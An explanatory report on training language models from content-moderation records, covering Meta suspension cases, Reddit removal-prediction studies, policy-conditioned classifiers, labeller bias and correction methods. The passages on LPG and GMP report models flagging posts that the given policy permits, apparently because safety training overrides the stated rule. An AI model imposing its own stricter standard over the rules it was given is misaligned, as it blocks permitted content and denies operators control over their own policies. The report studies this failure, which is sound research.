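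Camille Hanson's case shows how an appeal can make a wrong label look more reliable. Meta flagged the Facebook and Instagram accounts of her English-teaching business for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she couldn't ask for another review. Anyone who later used the data would see two matching decisions and might treat the second as independent confirmation of the first. But Constantin describes the appeal as automated, so the second decision may have repeated the first system's mistake. Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times raised.

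A suspension can also spread from one account to another. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, found that Meta had suspended the Instagram accounts of his podcast and of an equipment-hire service for queer and trans artists because it had already suspended a linked Facebook account. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that Meta's email gave no specific reason. When Soza Martínez followed the link to appeal, a message told him that Meta was examining his documents, though he hadn't submitted any. Meta says that it gives users the reasons the DSA requires. It hasn't conceded a mistake in this case, so the original suspension may have had some basis, but the connection between the accounts isn't evidence that the podcast broke a rule.

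### Why cases don't give an error rate

These cases show that certain kinds of wrong label exist, and a developer who knows the causes can screen for them, for instance by excluding suspensions that came from a security system. They don't show how common each kind is, because journalists mostly hear from people with large followings, press contacts or a political cause, and Meta is more likely to investigate when a journalist calls. Some of the restored accounts were suspended for unknown reasons. *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (Wells, 2026) reports on venues, publications and community figures that got their accounts back in September.

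Complaint counts are not a reliable measure of moderation errors. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals, but some of them may not have lost an account, and many people who did will never have seen the petition. Many of the comments to the Oversight Board came from users who said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child exploitation material, but many guilty users would say the same. Violations that stay up are even harder to count, because no banned user complains and the victim may not know whom to ask.

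A sound estimate would require a random sample of suspended accounts, including those whose owners never complained, and the posts that led to each suspension. Outside reviewers rarely get those posts, even for users who ask them for help. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta sent it the content in fewer than 100.

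## What models learn from moderation records and which corrections help

Language models can learn to predict what moderators will remove, though their accuracy varies a lot between communities. Three experiments on Reddit show this, but they share a weakness because they treat comments as acceptable speech simply because they stayed up.

### Training on Reddit removals

Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Content Moderation*, collected 1.8 million comments over three weeks from 56 subreddits in English, German, Spanish and French. They saved comments as they appeared and later checked which ones moderators had removed. Comments still up counted as "kept", whether or not a moderator had read them.

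The researchers trained their classifiers on English comments only. The best version used machine translation to turn comments in other languages into English before classifying them. The researchers scored this version by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random removed comment above a random kept one, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.67 on English comments and did about as well on the German, French and Spanish subreddits, which were not in its training data. The French result is uncertain because only about 115 of the French comments had been removed.

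Moderators mostly removed comments for reasons other than offence. In a sample the researchers read, 72% of the removed comments weren't offensive, compared with 80% of the kept ones. Moderators of a subreddit about the game Halo, for example, had removed a comment from someone disappointed with their Halo console. A classifier built to detect offensive language predicted removals better than chance (AUC 0.61), but not as well as the one trained on removals.

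In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took 5,000 removed and 5,000 surviving comments from each of 15 subreddits, using data Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected in 2016 and 2017. They trained a separate small model for each subreddit. The best kind of small model agreed with the labels 78% of the time on average, compared with 66% for GPT-4o, which was given the subreddit's rules but wasn't trained on its comments. GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so the comparison doesn't show that small trained models would still do better.

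Scores varied widely around the averages, from 91% on r/changemyview to 60% on r/AskReddit. Most models also did worse outside the subreddit they were trained on. Models trained elsewhere averaged 58% on r/askscience, where moderators enforce unusual local norms, which is not much better than chance.

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, tried to solve this by combining models. They trained one model on each of seven subreddits, combined the models' votes, and tested the result on 30 subreddits that were not in the training data. The best combination had an F1 score of 0.72, against 0.66 for a single model trained on all seven subreddits. One version's score ranged from 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 on r/Overwatch, which is about a video game.

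| Experiment | Measure | Communities used in training | New communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | AUC | 0.67 | 0.64–0.72 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Accuracy | 78% on average | 58–69% on average, in three subreddits |
| Goyal and colleagues | F1 | 0.61–0.87 | 0.72 |

Goyal and colleagues also trained five models that each specialised in one type of violation, such as incivility or spam. Their performance varied less across communities but peaked lower, at 0.67. The data didn't include the moderators' reasons, so the team used GPT-4o to infer which rule each removed comment had broken. In a check, its inferences were 87% accurate.

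### What a high score proves

In each of these experiments, the test labels came from the same source as the training labels and had the same flaws. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 removed comments and 1,000 that stayed up, and the community's members think 200 of the removed comments were fine and 50 of the others should have been removed. A model that agreed with the members every time would score 87.5%, while one that copied every moderator decision, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

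A model can only copy mistakes that follow a pattern, such as a filter always removing the word "idiot". Random mistakes lower its score, which is why Goyal and colleagues say noisy labels may have pushed their results in either direction. In *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025), flipping a quarter of the training labels at random lowered average scores by about 13%. Those labels came from an automated toxicity scorer, and each model trained on only 128 posts, so the drop might be smaller with a large moderation log.

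The best result in SLM-Mod, 91% agreement with moderators' labels, came from r/changemyview, where Koshy and colleagues found that users often disagreed with moderators about reported comments. A model can therefore match most of the labels and still often disagree with members. However, the two studies cover different years, and most of the comments that stayed up in SLM-Mod's data were probably never reported, which makes them easier to classify.

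Some of a model's apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. The r/changemyview models flagged some comments that moderators had left up, which did little more than mention a "delta", the point users award for a changed mind. The test counted these flags as errors, but moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data, and Zhan and colleagues concluded that the moderators had probably missed the flagged ones.

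A high score therefore shows that the model has learned a pattern in the removals, but determining whether that pattern comes from a norm, a policy or a filter requires labels from another source.

These experiments also don't show whether training on removals changes a model's wider values, because they tested the models only on moderation decisions. A model that learned to remove rude comments might become more deferential when it gives career advice, or it might not change at all. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a general model on real removals, a second on the same comments with shuffled labels, and a third on community members' judgements, then compare the copies' answers to moral and political questions unrelated to moderation.

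### Giving the model the policy

A developer can instead give a model the written policy along with each post, as Liu and colleagues did with Meta's enforcement tasks. When the policy changes, the developer edits the text and, in principle, doesn't need to retrain the model.

The difficulty is getting the model to use the policy. A model that has seen thousands of examples of hate speech can recognise most of it without using the rule, and will then make mistakes whenever the rule is unusual. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called Contradictory Example Training. Each training example consists of a policy, a post and a label, and the same post appears with different labels under different policies. For instance, a post that calls members of a religion stupid might violate a policy against all demeaning remarks but not one that bans only threats.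 The post alone doesn't determine the label, so the model has to use the policy.

They began with a moderately strict policy in each of seven areas, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales, and wrote four variations, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they then made small changes to each of these, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. This gave roughly 15 to 25 policies per area.

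The resulting model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters. On policies and posts held back from training, it had an F1 score of 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. On an outside hate speech dataset, the two tied at 84%. CoPE did worst on harassment, at 73%, though GPT-4o scored 30%. The tests covered only English.

The labels are less independent than they might appear. A moderation tool based on GPT-4 labelled each post twice, using two wordings of the same policy, and people mainly reviewed the posts on which the two labels differed. If the tool misread both wordings in the same way, the mistake could enter the training data without human review. The method also needs policies that leave little room for interpretation, so Chakrabarti and colleagues left out rules that depend on a claim's truth or its author's intent. Yet Reddit's moderators disagree most about rules that depend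 on intent or context.

According to CoPE's developers, its training data "deliberately precludes the internalization of any coherent set of values". That suits a company that wants its own rules enforced, but not someone who hopes to learn what people find unacceptable.

### Do models follow the rule they are given?

Detailed policies do help. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, which three team members had labelled under Bluesky's policy. The models flagged far too many posts when given only a short definition of each violation. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 0.41, and Bluesky's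 own moderation system scored 0.22. Only 27 posts in that sample broke the policy, so these scores are rough.

A model might score well here just because its default standard for harmful content resembles Bluesky's. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested policy-following more directly by taking posts and conversations that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the policy, and asking models to classify the content again. A model that follows the policy should now answer "safe" every time. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard, which was trained specifically to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7 points.

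Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that the special training weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. One model isn't much evidence for that, but the Bluesky tests are consistent with it. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to detect a fixed list of harms, had an F1 score of 0.24 on the random posts even when given Bluesky's policy. The general model it was built from scored 0.44. If training on one company's list of harms makes a model worse at applying anyone else's, training on one platform's takedowns could have the same effect. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that screen images, and finds that training on changing policies helped considerably.

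Models seem to struggle most when a rule permits something they would normally condemn. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on four sets of rules, including one for an esports chat that allowed most insults. GPT-4.1's precision was 72% under the rules for shopping reviews, which banned insults, but 51% under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training overrode the rule. Part of the drop may also be because the esports rules forbid much less, so fewer posts break them. Precision tends to fall when violations are rarer, even if a model is just as good at distinguishing them from permitted posts.

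*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing how a model applies two rules to the same text. One rule banned harmful intent and the other banned usable instructions for causing harm. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get away with murder breaks the first rule but not the second, since the question contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 labelled it as breaking both. On real chatbot conversations where the two rules called for different answers, GPT-5.2 got both right 17% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7%. The reference answers came from scores assigned by GPT-4.1. But when five people checked 200 examples, their majority verdict matched those answers 84% of the time for intent and 98% for instructions, so errors in the reference answers probably don't explain such low results.

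These failures make it risky to rely only on a policy in the prompt. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that communities also need thorough testing and other safeguards, and that they are tempted to skip both because the method looks easy. The problem also affects the records, because when a model makes a decision "under rule 4", the log will cite rule 4 even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

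### When models' decisions become labels

As platforms such as Meta replace human reviewers with AI, earlier models will produce a growing share of moderation labels. Research datasets already contain many such labels. GPT-4o supplied the rule violations for MoMoE, and a GPT-4 tool supplied most of the labels for CoPE. In GMP, three models voted on each post, and people decided only when all three disagreed.

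A vote among models doesn't correct a bias they all share. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had seven language models relabel comments from Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news articles. All seven tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that human raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with at least four "you"s. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

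This small error reverses a finding about how toxicity changes as a conversation gets deeper. Deep replies address somebody more often than opening comments do. By Haiku's labels, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each further level of reply, while by the human labels it falls slightly. Yue and Vance prove that even a labeller with very high overall agreement with people (a Cohen's kappa of 0.9) could produce a clear rise or a clear fall.

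The human labels in Civil Comments come from crowd workers, not moderators, and Yue and Vance didn't train a new model on the machine labels. If someone did, the new model might learn that addressing people directly is suspicious and flag more replies. It would add those replies to the log as violations, and the next model would learn from them.

Research on policing shows how such a loop can keep reinforcing itself. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) models a system that sends officers wherever past records show the most crime. Officers find crime only where they go, so the system keeps sending them back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates are. Adding crimes reported by residents to the records weakens the loop but doesn't remove it.

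The same arithmetic applies to a review queue. Suppose a platform divides its reviews between two languages in proportion to the violations it found in each last month. If 2% of posts in each language break the rules but the first language starts with 80% of the reviews, about 80% of the recorded violations will be in that language, so it will keep that share of the reviews indefinitely. If the reviews instead start out equal but the true rates are 2.2% and 2%, the ratio of reviews grows by a factor of 1.1 each month. After 25 months, the first language gets about eleven times as many reviews as the second, although its violation rate is only one tenth higher.

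Dividing the number of violations found by the number of posts reviewed would recover the true rates in this example, 2.2% and 2%. Ensign and colleagues found that adjusting the system's inputs for where officers had been sent let it learn the true crime rates. Both corrections require knowing how many cases someone checked, which a log of removals alone doesn't include. They also assume that whoever checks the cases judges them correctly. If the reviewer is a model that tends to flag posts for containing the word "you", counting its reviews won't correct that bias.

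### Which corrections have evidence behind them

Including approved posts is the correction with the best direct support. When their training data included approvals, Samory's classifiers were more accurate on comments that moderators had reviewed. Two recent experiments that put past decisions in the prompt as examples fit this result. Majumdar and colleagues showed models the ten most similar past Bluesky violations of each type, and the models flagged too much. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), however, similar past cases improved one model's scores by 5 to 22 points across three evaluations, which covered both Reddit comments and Facebook's policy. A likely reason for the difference, though nobody has tested it directly, is that the Bluesky examples were all violations, while at least the Reddit cases seem to have included comments that broke no rule.

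Good indirect evidence supports treating never-reviewed posts as unlabelled rather than acceptable. Majumdar and colleagues examined 1,000 Bluesky posts that closely resembled moderated ones but had no moderation label, and judged that 35% of them broke the policy. A developer who marked those posts "acceptable" would be wrong about a third of the time, on the posts where good training examples matter most. But none of the three Reddit experiments tested leaving such posts unlabelled. Methods for learning from unlabelled data, such as Elkan and Noto's, also rely on assumptions about which posts get removed, and moderation logs don't satisfy those assumptions.

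The case for storing the policy version, the language and the decision-maker with each label differs for each. CoPE's results show that a model can make good use of the policy text if its training requires it to, but the text has to be the version in force when the moderator made the decision. Zhan and colleagues paired removals from 2016 and 2017 with rules they downloaded from Reddit later, presumably the versions current at the time of download. Ye and colleagues found that moderators edited fewer than 1% of rules per week, often just to fix punctuation, but over several years even that rate could leave many labels attached to a rule the moderator never saw.

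When Ye and colleagues translated the English training data into French and trained a French model on it, the model did no better than guessing on French comments. Translating the French comments into English worked much better. A record should therefore keep the original text and note whether the reviewer or classifier saw a translation. In the Reddit logs, bots and people make different kinds of mistakes, but none of these experiments tested whether telling a model who made each decision improves the model.

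Keeping disagreement means storing every decision on a disputed post instead of only the last one. There is better evidence that this matters than that it improves a model. Alipour and colleagues found that on disputed Reddit cases, language models matched moderators' removals much more consistently than their approvals. A developer who discarded those cases wouldn't notice that weakness. How raters' votes are combined can also change a study's results. In Civil Comments, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a harmless one by the majority vote of all raters, but only 1.63 times as likely with one rater per comment.

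A developer can drop default decisions without an experiment to justify it, because nobody has judged the content. At Appeals Centre Europe, this would leave very few decisions about suspensions. The developer should record how many decisions they dropped, or the remaining cases will look more representative than they are.

The last correction is to add a random sample of posts judged by the people whose norms are at stake. A purely random sample is expensive because violations are rare. At the rate Majumdar and colleagues found on Bluesky, collecting 500 violations would mean judging about 18,500 posts. Yue and Vance offer a cheaper method, in which a model's scores help decide which comments people label. Because the researchers know each comment's chance of selection, they can correct for it. A simple version for estimating the number of objectionable posts is

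estimate = Σ *f* + Σ (*y* − *f*) / *p*

where *f* is the model's label for a post (1 for objectionable, 0 for acceptable), *y* is the human label and *p* is the post's chance of selection. The first sum covers all posts and the second only those that people checked.

For example, suppose a model flags 5,000 of 100,000 posts. People check a tenth of the flagged posts and reject 200 flags. They also check a hundredth of the other posts and find 19 that the model should have flagged. The corrected estimate of posts that should be flagged is 5,000 − 200 × 10 + 19 × 100 = 4,900. The model's total was nearly right, but about 2,000 of its flags were wrong and it missed about 1,900 posts.

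In Yue and Vance's simulated audits, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out the false rise in toxicity found with Haiku. The method corrects an estimate, but they didn't use it to retrain a model. It also can't correct for labels from the wrong people. Yue and Vance's human labels came from crowd workers, and the Bluesky labels came from the researchers. A developer would have to ask the members of a parents' group to learn its norm about breastfeeding photographs.
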